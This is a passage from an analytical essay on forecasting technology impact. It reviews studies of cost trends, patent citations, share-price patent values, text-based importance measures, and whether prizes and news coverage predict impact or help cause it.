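Looking only at successful technologies, such as solar panels and batteries, can easily make experts seem timid, but experts have also been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of American nuclear power costs that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. A trend forecast would have helped, because recorded costs were already rising. Way and colleagues also point out that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Carbon capture, for example, has not become any cheaper in fifty years of commercial use. A long record of falling costs is therefore unusual, which makes it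 informative to a forecaster.

### When there is no record to extend

One objection to relying on measured performance and cost is that a new technology has no track record. Nobody can estimate a trend from one or two prices, and according to CMCC's summary, experts are often the only source for emerging technologies. The three opinion signals (prizes, citations and media attention) are most valuable at this stage.

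One reply uses citations to study whole technologies rather than to judge individual inventions. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, tried to predict how fast 30 technologies improve from their patents alone. They defined each technology by what it does and the scientific principle it uses, and gathered its patents. They then measured each patent's centrality, which is how often it lies on the chains of citations that link earlier patents to later ones. To keep a patent's age or field from distorting its score, they compared the score with those from randomly shuffled versions of the citation network.

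The best predictor was the average centrality of the patents that a technology's own patents cite, which accounted for 64% of the variation in improvement rates. One possible reason is that technologies near the centre of the patent network can use more advances from other fields. The measure also avoids the long wait for forward citations, since the cited patents are older and have already had time to be cited. An earlier version of the method, which MIT News reported in 2015, used forward citations along with how recent the patents were.

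Triulzi and Magee (2020) published the measured and estimated rates in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*. The table includes some of them.

| Technology | Measured improvement per year | Estimate from patents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optical telecommunication | 65.1% | 37.5% |
| Wireless telecommunication | 50.4% | 42.5% |
| Electronic computation | 33.0% | 102.0% |
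| Genome sequencing | 29.3% | 12.4% |
| Solar photovoltaics | 9.5% | 16.1% |
| Wind turbines | 9.2% | 6.6% |
| Hybrid corn | 1.2% | 4.8% |

The estimates from patents are within a factor of two of the measured rate for 21 of the 30 technologies. That is accurate enough to distinguish a fast-improving technology, such as wireless communication, from a slow one, such as corn, but small differences in a yearly rate compound. Over 20 years, solar power would improve almost sevenfold at its measured rate and about 25-fold at its estimated rate.

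Citations work much better here than they did for single patents, probably because they are averaged over many patents. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the averages of large groups also followed value closely. The 30 technologies have about 17,000 patents each on average, and a technology with only a dozen would give a far less reliable estimate.

Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, extended the method to 1,757 technologies that cover 97% of American patents. They estimated improvement rates from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for a kind of network management software. The highest estimates are somewhat doubtful because hardly anyone has measured long-term performance in software, and the fastest of the 30 technologies used to derive the formula improved by only 65% a year.

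Another response is to keep consulting experts but ask them easier questions. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's components are and how much customization they need. They then projected costs using the past learning rates of technologies with similar traits. When they tested this on wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83–100%. This is promising, but the test covered only three energy technologies. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), on machines that make hydrogen from water, reports that even with the same learning rate, results can depend heavily on modelling choices, such as whether companies in one region learn from production in another.

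### Falling costs and demand

All of these tests score forecasts of cost or performance. None measures how often a technology with a good trend went on to have a large impact, so the trend has no likelihood ratio to compare with those for citations. A technology can improve quickly without having a large impact. In Farmer and Lafond's data, titanium sponge, the raw form of the metal, got cheaper by about 10% a year, the same rate as solar modules, but only solar modules are now challenging fossil fuels.

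Fuel cells are a more awkward example. In Triulzi and Magee's data, the power that a dollar of fuel cell provides rose by 14.4% a year between 1970 and 1996, while the energy that a kilogram of battery stores rose by 7% a year. Someone who compared these rates in the late 1990s would have bet on hydrogen cars, which failed, over battery cars, which eventually succeeded. (The two measures are not really comparable, and the fuel cell rate rests on five data points.)

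Defenders can reply that forecasters should look at how far a technology is from its rivals as well as how fast it is improving. Farmer and Lafond imagine a rival that costs a third as much as solar modules and isn't getting cheaper. If solar's cost falls 10% a year, solar probably catches up in about 11 years. Demand is much easier to predict after that, because buyers can get the same thing for less. This approach works for electricity, which everyone can price by the kilowatt-hour, but much less well for a product that does something new, since no one knows yet what buyers will pay for it.

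In *Blinded by the Hype* (2022), Vinsel and Funk suggested using sales to check demand, because people buy what they find useful and easy to use. They put the AI market at $17 billion, compared with $446 billion for e-commerce in 2000, and concluded that businesses were not adopting AI in transformative ways. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later. Sales are reliable evidence of demand, but they are already a kind of impact, so they come late as a predictor.

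Rosenberg's essay on uncertainty raises a deeper objection, that even inventors misjudge what their inventions are for. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to carry messages between two points that wires couldn't connect, such as ships at sea. An engineer tracking radio's performance then would presumably have measured the distance and reliability of those messages, and the trend would have given no hint of broadcasting. Someone has to choose what to measure, so measurement still depends on opinion. Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, who wrote a book on technology bubbles, made a related point in *Combatting Tech Hype*, a reply to Funk in Issues in Science and Technology. They argued that traditional economic analysis is of little help when a new technology's future is fundamentally uncertain, and that analysts need to study the stories people tell about it.

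The best answer to Rosenberg is that a forecaster can sometimes predict that a technology will matter without knowing how. If a component that many products could use improves by half every year, engineers will probably find uses for it that its inventors never considered. The laser fit this description after engineers joined it to optical fibre. Optical telecommunication improved faster than any of the other 29 technologies in Triulzi and Magee's data, and someone who noticed this in the 1990s could have expected large consequences without foreseeing streaming video. But their data on it begin in 1988, so they could not have helped the Bell Labs lawyers deciding whether to patent the laser almost 30 years earlier.

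## Which kind of impact each signal tracks

Supporters of citations, prizes and press coverage sometimes disagree because they have different outcomes in mind. To find out which signal best tracks an outcome, researchers need to compare two or more signals against it. They have done this for private value, historic importance, use in later inventions and social benefit, but have mostly left out prizes.

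### Private value

In 2001 IBM received a patent on a system that let airline passengers reserve a place in the queue for the toilet. Its 21 citations put it in the top 20% of that year's patents. But IBM's share price slipped slightly when the patent came out, and the company later stopped paying the renewal fee. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2012), in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, use this example to show that a heavily cited patent can bring its owner little profit.

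They estimated each patent's private value from share prices. The American patent office issues patents on Tuesdays, so they knew when investors learned that an application had succeeded. For 1.8 million patents issued between 1926 and 2010, they measured how much the owner's share price moved over three days, minus the movement of the whole market. Prices move for many other reasons too, so they used a formula to estimate how much of the company's value came from the patent:

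expected gain = δR + √δ × σ × φ(z)/[1 − Φ(z)], where z = −√δ × R/σ

Here R is the price movement, σ is the typical size of movements unrelated to the patent, δ is the share of the variation that comes from patents, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. Prices are only slightly more volatile than usual after a patent is issued, so Kogan and colleagues put δ at 0.0145. They assume that a patent never lowers a company's value, which keeps the estimate positive even if the price falls. They then multiply the result by the company's market value, and by 2.27 because investors had expected slightly more than half of applications to succeed.

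Suppose a company worth $10 billion receives one patent, and its share price typically moves 3% over three days for other reasons. If the price exactly follows the market, the formula values the patent at about $65 million. If the price beats the market by 3%, the value rises only to about $69 million. For a company worth $1 billion, the two figures would be $6.5 million and $6.9 million. The estimate for a single patent therefore depends much more on the owner's size than on how investors reacted, unless the reaction is enormous. (Shares in Genex, a small biotechnology company, beat the market by 67% in three days after it received a patent on engineered binding proteins in 1990.)

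Kogan and colleagues compared these values with citations, allowing for company size. Near the median, one more citation went with a value 0.1% to 3.2% higher, depending on what else they held constant. This link is weak, but it doesn't seem to be a coincidence, because on average it disappeared when they gave each patent a random issue date within the same year and recalculated the values 500 times.

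The companies' later growth is a better test. Kogan and colleagues added up each company's patents in a year, weighted by either share-price value or citations, and adjusted the total for the company's size. The table shows how much faster a company grew over the next five years if its total was one standard deviation higher.

| Growth over five years | Patents weighted by share-price value | Patents weighted by citations |
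| --- | --- | --- |
| Profits | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| Output | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| Capital | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| Employees | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Productivity | 2.4% | 1.0% |

Share prices did better than citations in every row of the table. With both measures in the same equation, the share-price results hardly changed, while many citation results became statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Some of this advantage may be artificial, since a share price reflects everything investors expect from a company, not only its patents. To reduce the problem, Kogan and colleagues tried dividing by the company's market value instead of the book value of its assets, which made the estimates about a third smaller. They also checked whether the result came from investors giving more attention to fast-growing companies. Accounting for how often the *Wall Street Journal* mentioned each company made little difference,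 which suggests that press attention doesn't explain the result. This test doesn't show whether coverage of a technology predicts profits.

The two measures differed most in how a company's innovation related to its rivals' performance. If a company's competitors had one standard deviation more innovation by the share-price measure, its own output was 5.1% lower and its profits 3.8% lower after five years. Competitors' innovation as measured by citations was not associated with such losses. With both measures in the equation, rivals' highly cited patents were associated with faster growth at the company. A plausible explanation is that citations mostly reflect knowledge that other companies can use, whereas share prices reflect profits, some of which come at competitors' expense. An investor and a science minister could therefore reasonably prefer different signals for the same patents.

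However, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2024) show mathematically in *Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation* that the share-price method undervalues the most valuable patents and overvalues the least valuable ones. It assumes that every patent comes from the same distribution of values, so it understates differences between groups of patents. This matters less when researchers use the values to explain something else, such as company growth, although the margins of error come out too narrow. The comparison of growth above is therefore fairly reliable, but citations are probably linked more closely to private value than the 0.1% to 3.2% range indicates. The same may be true of the 0.09 correlation that Xu and colleagues found for single patents, which also relies on share-price values.

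Among the most exceptional patents, citations may not track private value at all. IESE Insight's *Many of the patents companies file are useless* summarizes research by Giacomo Marchesini and Giovanni Valentini, who found that only 9% of technological breakthroughs (measured by citations) were also economic breakthroughs (measured by share prices). For example, a 2002 Coca-Cola patent on adding carbon dioxide to drinks in the dispenser received only four citations in a decade but ranked in the top 1% of its class for economic value. A patent on wearable health monitors, filed in 2000 by a small company called Healthetech, collected hundreds of citations, some from Apple and Garmin. Healthetech lacked the factories and partners to profit from it, and the patent lapsed.

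Whether 9% is low depends on how many patents count as breakthroughs. If each group contained the top 1%, chance would produce a 1% overlap, so a highly cited patent would be nine times as likely as average to be highly valuable. If each contained the top 10%, a 9% overlap would be no better than chance. The school's summary also says the relationship turns negative for the most extreme inventions, but the abstract of the research article, *When creation and capture diverge*, says only that the correlation disappears.

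### Historic importance

Some patents attract citations without being important. In 2002, five-year-old Steven Olson received a patent for a "method of swinging on a swing". It has 11 citations, including some from patents on DNA-binding proteins, whereas the median patent since 1947 received three in its first ten years. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) points out that patent examiners added many of these citations, and proposes measuring importance from the text of patents instead.

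Their idea is that an important patent reads differently from earlier patents but resembles later ones. They first give each word or phrase in a patent a weight:

weight = (the term's share of the patent's words) × log[earlier patents/(1 + earlier patents that contain the term)]

The usual version of this formula counts all documents, not just earlier ones. That would be a mistake here. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent on an electric motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", but so many later patents used it that the usual formula would treat it as an ordinary phrase with little meaning. Kelly and colleagues count only the patents that came before the older patent in each pair, so the phrase keeps a high weight in Tesla's patent. They then score the similarity of the two patents from 0 (no terms in common) to 1 (the same terms in the same proportions), and calculate

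importance = total similarity to patents filed in the next ten years/total similarity to patents filed in the previous five

The test of the measure used about 250 historically significant patents from online lists. The table gives the average rank of these patents among all patents, where 1 is the top and 0.5 is what random selection would give.

| How they ranked the patents | Text | Citations |
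| --- | --- | --- |
| Against all patents | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| After subtracting the average for the year of issue | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Only against patents from the same year | 0.78 | 0.69 |

Citations look almost useless in the first row, mostly because the patent office did not record them consistently before 1947. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent received its first recorded citation in 1956 and had only ten by 2018. Once the researchers adjusted for the year, citations did nearly as well as text. But they counted citations over the whole period, more than a century for some patents, while the text measure covered at most the next ten years.

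Neither measure would help much in finding a single historic patent. The data contain over nine million patents, so a patent with a rank of 0.78 has about two million ahead of it. The text measure also placed pasteurization and Morse code in the bottom 20%. The 250 patents came from lists of famous inventions, so the test can't show how many forgotten patents scored just as highly.

The full text measure can't be calculated until ten years after a patent is filed, which is too late for an early signal. Kelly and colleagues also tried windows of one and five years. Patents that scored well in these shorter windows went on to receive more citations, even compared with patents that had the same number of citations so far. Text therefore seems to provide some information sooner than citations do. But the test used later citations as its outcome, so we can't tell from it whether early text would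 have identified the historic patents.

### Use in later inventions

Scientists and inventors do not always value the same research. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (Ke, 2018) examined the 919,222 biomedical papers that American patents had cited by 2013, about 4% of the papers in the main biomedical database. Papers cited more by other papers also tended to be cited more by patents, but the rank correlation was only 0.23. Of the 1% of papers most cited by patents, 18% were also among the 1% most cited by other papers.

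The overlap is 18%, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Being among the most cited papers in science therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 22 for being among the most cited in patents. A forecaster who relied on scientific citations would still miss 82% of the papers most cited in patents.

Two extreme cases help explain why. O. H. Lowry's 1951 article on measuring protein has more than 275,000 citations from papers and only 247 from patents, presumably because laboratories use the method constantly but inventors rarely need to mention it. A 1988 article by E. Lazar and colleagues on mutations in a growth factor has 1,938 citations from patents and 44 from papers. It seems unlikely that almost 2,000 inventions depended on an article that scientists mostly ignored. Lawyers may have copied the reference from one application to the next, in which case the article's technological impact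 is much smaller than its patent citations suggest.

Paper citations have the advantage of arriving earlier than patent citations. Almost all the papers in Ke's data received a citation from another paper within five years, but only 30% received one from a patent. Citations from papers peaked after a median of four years, and citations from patents after eight. This makes early paper citations a useful signal of later use in patents, as Poege and colleagues also found in a much larger study. Ke's figures use citations through 2013, so they describe how closely the two kinds of impact are related but don't test a forecast.

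Citations from papers are least informative about research that inventors discover late. Of the papers in the top 1% of sleeping beauties judged by citations from patents, only 5% were also in the top 1% judged by citations from papers.

### Social benefit

Britain has unusually good records of how research has helped people outside universities. In 2014 its Research Excellence Framework, which decides how much core research funding each university gets, asked universities for case studies of research that had affected the economy, health, public policy or other parts of society. Expert panels graded each case study, with four stars as the top grade. Because the panels judged benefit directly, after reading the evidence, their grades are a useful yardstick for other measures.

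Ravenscroft, Liakata and colleagues (2017) matched 1,052 papers to 647 of the case studies in *Measuring scientific impact beyond academia*. The published grades cover whole departments, so they averaged the papers' scores by department, giving 235 groups, and compared these averages with the grades. They also tested the h-index and a score from the company Altmetric. The h-index is the largest number h for which an author or case study has h papers with at least h citations each. The Altmetric score counts mentions in news articles and on social media.

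| Measure | Correlation with impact grade |
| --- | --- |
| Citations, adjusted for field and year | 0.035 |
| h-index of the authors | −0.005 |
| h-index of the case study | 0.141 |
| Altmetric score | −0.080 |

None of these measures predicted the grades well. A model combining several of them did slightly worse than guessing the average grade every time.

This is weaker evidence against citations and online attention than it seems. Universities had chosen what they thought were their best examples, and about three-quarters of the grades were three or four stars. A signal could separate useful research from useless research and still fail to separate good case studies from excellent ones. Altmetric also had no score for about 40% of the papers.

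Bornmann, Haunschild and Adams (2018), in *Do altmetrics assess societal impact in a comparable way to case studies?*, avoided the first problem by adding a comparison group. Of the 138,309 papers they studied, 11,822 only supported a case study, 120,784 were only papers that universities had submitted as their best research, and 5,703 were both. They compared how often each group was mentioned with how often other papers from the same field and year were mentioned.

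The papers behind the case studies had significantly fewer citations than the papers submitted as the best research, but significantly more mentions in policy documents, Wikipedia and news reports. The difference in mentions was greatest for policy documents, smaller for blogs and Facebook, and close to zero for Twitter. Research with a social use therefore seems to get more news coverage, but not more citations.

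But when Bornmann and colleagues compared online attention with the panels' impact grades, the correlations were negative or close to zero, as in the earlier study. Attention may help show whether research has any social use, but not how much good it did. Bornmann and colleagues suggest that the panels were looking for a causal link between the research and a change in society, which a count of mentions can't show.

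Expert judgments of academic quality correlate closely with citations. Bornmann and colleagues combined nine studies of how British panels graded research papers and found an average correlation of 0.71 between the panels' grades and citations. The same panel system's judgments of another kind of impact hardly correlate with citations.

These results have limited use in forecasting. Bornmann and colleagues collected the attention data in 2017, three years after the assessment, so some of the mentions may have come after the benefit was already clear. Mentions in policy documents are also partly the outcome itself, because the case studies could claim influence on policy as a benefit. An earlier study by Haunschild and Bornmann found that policy documents had mentioned fewer than 0.5% of papers, so a forecaster who waited for such a mention would miss almost every paper.

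The best evidence that citations track social benefit is still Trajtenberg's study of CT scanners, but it measured the gains to buyers of one product. The British case studies range from clinical medicine to museums, and nobody has a common unit for adding up their benefits.

### Economic spread

A technology can also matter because many companies adopt it and hire people to work with it. Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024) traced this for 1,286 technologies in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*. They started with about three million American patents and extracted two-word phrases, such as "cloud computing", that were not in common use before 1970. They kept phrases whose patents had at least 1,000 citations in total (after adjusting for field and year), and used Wikipedia to remove those that did not describe a technology. They then kept only technologies whose patenting had grown by at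 least 10% a year for five years.

They then searched for these phrases in about 200 million job adverts and in the transcripts of 321,373 earnings calls, in which company executives discuss their results with investors. They called a technology economically impactful if at least 100 calls mentioned it, and 276 of the 1,286 technologies met that threshold.

| Earnings calls that mention the technology | Average number of patents | Average number of job adverts |
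| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 or more | 7,682 | 141,634 |
| 10 to 99 | 4,287 | 26,128 |
| Fewer than 10 | 3,005 | 1,165 |

From the bottom group to the top, the number of patents rises less than threefold, while the number of job adverts rises more than a hundredfold. Among technologies with enough patents to get on the list, the number of patents is a poor predictor of how widely employers use them. Mentions in earnings calls are a much better predictor, accounting for 57% of the variation in job adverts.

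The study doesn't show that executives can predict which technologies will spread. Kalyani and colleagues used the mentions to define impact, and the calls (2002 to 2019) overlap in time with the job adverts (2010 to 2019), so executives were often talking about technologies that companies were already hiring for. The study also can't test citations fairly, because a technology with few citations could not get on the list. It has no data on prizes or newspapers.

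Their data could show how well a technology's citations in its first few years predict whether it later reaches 100 calls. The base rate would be 21%, far higher than for new technologies in general, because selecting on citations, Wikipedia and patent growth had already removed most of the failures. Very old technologies would cause a different problem, because Kalyani and colleagues warn that a technology can become so common that job adverts no longer mention it, as has happened with electricity.

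For the economy as a whole, Kelly and colleagues counted the patents in the top 10% by their text measure and divided by the American population. When this number was one standard deviation higher, annual productivity growth was 0.5% to 2% higher over the next ten years. But their measure needs ten years of later patents to identify a breakthrough, so no one could calculate the number until the ten years of growth were over.

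### Testing all three signals together

No published study seems to have compared citations, prizes and press coverage on the same set of technologies. Bornmann and colleagues come closest, with data on citations, news mentions and expert grades. But they studied papers rather than technologies, and grading every submission is different from awarding prizes to a few.

A proper comparison would list the technologies that first appeared around a date old enough for their outcomes to be clear, such as 1995. The phrase search that Kalyani and colleagues used would work well for this, provided researchers dropped its filters for citations, Wikipedia and patent growth, which remove the failures. They would then record the three signals after one, three and five years, using only what a forecaster could have seen at the time. They would need to choose the prizes and newspapers in advance, and adjust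 citations for field and year.

Researchers should measure impact with sources other than the three signals, since using later citations would favor early citations, and using later prizes would favor early prizes. Job adverts could measure economic spread, patent renewal fees and sales could measure private value, and historians who haven't seen the signals could judge importance. Researchers could estimate the likelihood ratios on technologies from 1995 and check them on a second group from 2000. They should also measure how much each signal improves predictions based on the other two.

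The study would have to be large. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 technologies come to matter, and that a prize goes to 10 of these and to 49 of the others. The prize's likelihood ratio is 10, but with so few winners the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 19. Including more awards would narrow the interval, but it would mix prizes that are hard to win with easier ones.

Until someone does this, forecasters have to combine results from different samples. In the table, "strong" means several large studies support a link between the signal and the outcome, "moderate" means the support is real but limited, and "weak" means the support is small or indirect. The table omits performance and cost trends because tests of those trends measure how well they predict later costs rather than impact.

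| Outcome | Citations | Prizes | Press coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Later science | Moderate: early citation patterns predict later prominence in biotechnology | Weak: the major prizes usually come after the work has spread | No direct test |
| Later inventions | Strong for citations to papers, even after three years; citations to patents come slowly | Weak: patents linked to the R&D 100 Awards have more citations, but publicity may explain some of this | No direct test |
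| Historic importance | Moderate after several years, very weak after one | Weak: famous winners, but no record of the losers | Weak: magazine lists include some successes and miss others |
| Private value | Strong for large groups of patents, weak for single ones | Weak: owners were more likely to renew patents on award-winning farm inventions | No direct test for technologies |
| Social benefit | Conflicting: a close link for CT scanners, almost none for British case studies | No direct test | Weak: more news mentions for useful research, but no link to its grades |
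| Economic spread | No direct test of early citations | No direct test: the Queen's Award requires sales that have already happened | Weak: most of the car fuels that attracted waves of coverage failed, at least at first |

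## Whether the signals foresee impact or help to cause it

A prize or a newspaper story can bring money and people to a technology. If the technology then succeeds, the prize or story will seem to have predicted a success that it may have helped cause.

In an invented example, 12% of the technologies that win a certain prize go on to have large impact, compared with 2% of all others. If the jury had chosen the same technologies but kept its choices secret, 8% of them would have succeeded. The jury's foresight therefore accounts for six points of the gap, and the publicity and encouragement of the prize account for the other four. A forecaster who hears that a technology has won should put its chances at 12%, whatever the split between foresight and publicity. But a foundation that funds the prize raises the winners' chances by only four points.

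Nobody can observe the 8%, because juries announce their choices. Researchers have used substitutes, such as similar topics that won no prize, papers that winners published before their prizes, and a newspaper that was not on sale.

### Research topics before and after a prize

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) conducted the largest study of this kind, *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*. They linked 405 prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, to 11,539 research topics in 19 disciplines. They counted a topic as prizewinning if a winner had published at least ten papers on it, starting before the prize. This loose rule gives about four topics per award, so some of them probably had little to do with the work the jury honored.

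They then looked for topics in the same discipline that had won no prize but had developed in the same way. They compared topics on six yearly measures: papers, citations, citations to the topic's leading scientists, continuing researchers, newcomers, and researchers who were among the most cited in the whole discipline. The distance between topics i and j was

distance = average of (log Yᵢ − log Yⱼ)² over the six measures and 11 years

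Here Y is the value of a measure in a given year, and the 11 years are the year of the prize and the ten before it. Because of the logarithms, a gap between 10 and 20 papers counts as much as a gap between 100 and 200. For each prizewinning topic, Jin and colleagues listed up to 40 of the closest candidates. An optimization program then picked five, so that the prizewinning and matched topics, as groups, did not differ significantly on any measure in any year.

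The prizewinning and matched topics began to diverge the year after the prize. Ten years later, the prizewinning topics had 40% more papers and 33% more citations a year than the matched topics. They also had 55% more continuing researchers, 37% more newcomers and 47% more of the discipline's most cited scientists.

Brian Uzzi said in Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon, finds study* that money doesn't seem to drive science, and that "it is a prize that has that effect". The study itself is more cautious and describes the relationship as non-causal. It uses difference-in-differences, subtracting the growth of matched topics from that of prizewinning topics over the same years. The result measures the prize's effect only if both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Because juries don't choose winners at random, that assumption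 may not hold.

Since the topics grew identically before the prize, juries weren't simply picking topics that were already growing faster by these measures. But they could still have known something that the measures didn't yet reflect. Jury members read papers closely and talk to colleagues, so they may hear early that a new instrument works or that a laboratory has solved a stubborn problem. Topics chosen with such foresight would grow like their matches before the prize and faster afterwards, as the prizewinning topics did. The timing is some evidence against this explanation, since the juries would have had to foresee the right year as well as the right topic.

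The choice of matched topics may also exaggerate the gap. If Jin and colleagues used only topics that never won a prize, they left out any topic that grew quickly later and then won one, so the remaining topics would grow more slowly than a fair comparison group.

They did test whether research grants explain the growth, using records of US National Institutes of Health funding for 2,853 of the topics. Before the prize, prizewinning topics had no more of these grants than their matches, and the number stayed flat afterwards. Grants from other sources might still have contributed to the growth.

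Prizes for recent work preceded the most growth. If a prize came one standard deviation sooner after the work it honored, the topic's later lead in citations was 14.6% larger, whereas prize money made a difference of only 1.9%. Uzzi's explanation is that scientists see a prize for new work as a sign of opportunities to come, and a prize for old work as a sign that the best ones have gone. But juries that honor recent work also pick younger topics, which may have more room to grow anyway.

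Two details make the 40% less impressive for forecasters. Only 60% of the prizewinning topics grew more than their matches, when about half would have done so by chance, so news of a prize modestly improves a forecast by someone who already knows a topic's growth record. Also, all six measures describe scientific activity, and a topic can gain thousands of papers and many new researchers without producing anything that people outside science use.

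### Papers that the winners had already written

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for work of the same quality, and called this the Matthew effect. One of his examples was the French Academy. It has only 40 members, so many people who were almost as able occupied an imaginary "41st chair" and received much less honor.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American foundation, appoints leading biomedical researchers as investigators and gives them large budgets. *Matthew*, a 2012 working paper by Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (published as an article in 2014), compared these investigators with similarly accomplished scientists who were not appointed. Because the budgets could improve the investigators' later research, Azoulay and colleagues studied papers published before the appointment. The appointment could not have made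 those papers better, but it could have made people think more highly of them.

The study paired 3,636 papers by future investigators with papers by winners of less prestigious early-career prizes. The papers in each pair came from the same journal and year, had about the same number of authors, and had almost the same number of citations when the investigator was appointed. About half of the investigators' earlier papers had no good match, so the results may not hold for the most unusual papers.

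Papers that were two or more years old at the time of the appointment received hardly any extra citations. Papers from the year just before it received about 24 more citations over the next ten years than the matched papers, which averaged 68. This 35% gain is enough to move a paper from the 72nd percentile to the 81st. The gain was about twice as large in less prestigious journals, and it was also larger for papers in new areas of research and for investigators who had been less eminent. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that a prize matters most when readers are unsure how good the work is.

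That probably explains part of the pattern, but foresight could explain some of it too. A paper published only a year earlier has almost no citation record, so the matching is weakest for the papers that gained. The selection panel may have read such a paper, recognized that it was exceptional, and appointed its author partly because of it. The gain mostly disappeared for papers with several years of citations to match on. The 35% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the award's effect on new papers.

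*Standing on the shoulders of giants* (Betancourt, Jochem and Otner, 2022) avoids much of this problem by looking at papers that the Nobel physics committee had no reason to judge. It compares the earlier papers of winners' coauthors with those of the coauthors of nominees who didn't win. After the prize, the papers by winners' coauthors gained 59% in citations relative to the others. The gain was 29% for papers that a coauthor had published before first working with the winner. Sleeping beauties by winners' coauthors also attracted attention sooner.

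The committee's foresight about the winner is unlikely to explain a 29% gain for a coauthor's earlier papers. The main alternative to the prize causing that gain is that coauthors often work in the same specialty, and the prize may go to specialties that are about to grow anyway.

Some of the attention that a prize brings comes at the expense of similar work. In *Status Spillovers* (2016), Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart followed papers on subjects close to those of new Hughes investigators. On average, citations to these neighboring papers fell substantially after the appointment, compared with papers on unrelated subjects. Researchers have limited time to read, and may cite the prizewinner's paper instead. In new fields, however, the neighboring papers gained citations, perhaps because the prize convinced outsiders that the whole field was worth taking seriously.

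This finding is compatible with Jin and colleagues' because Reschke and colleagues followed existing papers, while Jin and colleagues counted everything published on a topic, including papers by newcomers. A topic can grow while older papers close to the winner's lose readers. If two established technologies compete for the same researchers, a forecaster should therefore treat a prize for one as slightly bad news for the other.

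### Patents after the Crystal Palace

The economists Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas studied patenting, an outcome closer to technology. After juries gave prizes to finished exhibits at the Crystal Palace exhibition of 1851, American patenting rose 40% in the prizewinning technologies compared with the other exhibits. The result held when they allowed for earlier trends and the quality of the patents. Their comparison with technologies described on the front page of *Scientific American* suggests that prizes encouraged invention largely by publicizing promising fields.

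If so, a prize and a press story have much the same effect, and a forecaster who has counted one should give the other less weight. But the Crystal Palace evidence has the same weakness as the evidence on research topics, because the juries may have recognized which technologies were about to attract inventors.

The Royal Agricultural Society of England came closer to removing the judges' foresight by setting some of its prize categories in strict rotation, so the organizers couldn't steer those prizes toward fashionable technologies. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, found that the Society's prizes between 1839 and 1939 drew many more competitors. Patents from the same period were also better, especially when the categories rotated. This is good evidence that prizes can cause invention. But the Society announced its categories in advance, which gave inventors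 something to work toward, and a medal for finished work may do less to encourage invention.

Prizes seem to cause some of the growth that follows them, particularly when the work is new and few people know about it. Measured gains are close to zero for winners' papers that were already a few years old, about 40% for topics and patents, and 59% for the earlier papers of Nobel winners' coauthors. Part of the larger gains may come from juries picking work that would have grown anyway. Even 59% is small compared with the difference between an ordinary technology and one that changes an industry. If prizewinners are many times as likely as others to have large impact, most of that advantage must come from the jury's choice of winners.

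### Citations that lead to more citations

Researchers often find papers through the reference lists of other papers, so a paper with many citations is easier to find and cite again. This rich-get-richer effect can make an early citation count look like a better predictor of impact than it is.

Suppose two equally good papers appear in the same month. By luck, one gets four citations in its first year and the other gets two. If later researchers cite each paper in proportion to the citations it already has, the first gets two of every three new citations on average. After 60 more citations between them, the expected totals are 44 and 22. The early count predicted the later one, even though the papers were equally good.

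Studies that use early citations to predict later ones can't easily separate the rich-get-richer effect from quality. Weis and Jacobson's DELPHI system, which predicts a paper's later position in the citation network, has this problem. Researchers can avoid it by choosing outcomes that citations are unlikely to influence. Hospitals presumably didn't look up patent citations before buying CT scanners, so the rich-get-richer effect can't explain why Trajtenberg's citation counts matched the scanners' value to buyers. It can't explain the link between citations and share prices either, because investors reacted within days of a patent's issue, when it had few or no citations.

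For these outcomes, impact is more likely to cause citations than the reverse. A scanner that sells well attracts competitors, who patent improvements and cite the original. Citations made after the product has succeeded therefore reflect its impact rather than predict it.

Early citations to papers are the signal most likely to predict impact rather than help cause it. Poege and colleagues counted citations from only the first three years after publication, and found that patents built on highly cited papers were worth more by measures that don't depend on citations. Companies may find a well-cited paper more easily, but that alone wouldn't make the resulting patent more valuable.

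### A newspaper strike and a series of tweets

A 1978 strike at the *New York Times* gave researchers a chance to separate editors' foresight from the effect of publicity. According to a university press release (UCSD, 1991), the sociologist David Phillips and his collaborators first compared *New England Journal of Medicine* articles from 1979 that the *Times* had covered with others in the same category of the same issue. The covered articles received 73% more scientific citations in the first year, and significantly more in each of the ten years after publication.

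Phillips concluded that the *Times* did more than pick out articles that would have done well anyway. During the strike from August to November 1978, the newspaper's staff continued to produce a reduced edition for the record but didn't sell it to the public. The medical articles covered in that edition had the editors' approval without the publicity, and they did not have the same advantage in citations.

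If he is right, almost all of the 73% was an effect of coverage. But the strike spanned only about a dozen issues of a weekly journal, and with so few articles a real difference could easily go unnoticed. *How open science helps researchers succeed*, a review of the benefits of open publishing, describes the study as small and the evidence for a citation advantage from news coverage as tentative. Newspapers may also have mattered more to doctors in 1979 than they do now that doctors can search the literature online.

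More recent evidence on news coverage is weaker still. *Correlations between the selection of topics by news media and scientific journals* reports that in over half of cases, journals published more articles on similar subjects after a paper received at least 100 mentions in mainstream media. Journalists and scientists may have been responding to the same events, so this doesn't show that one influenced the other.

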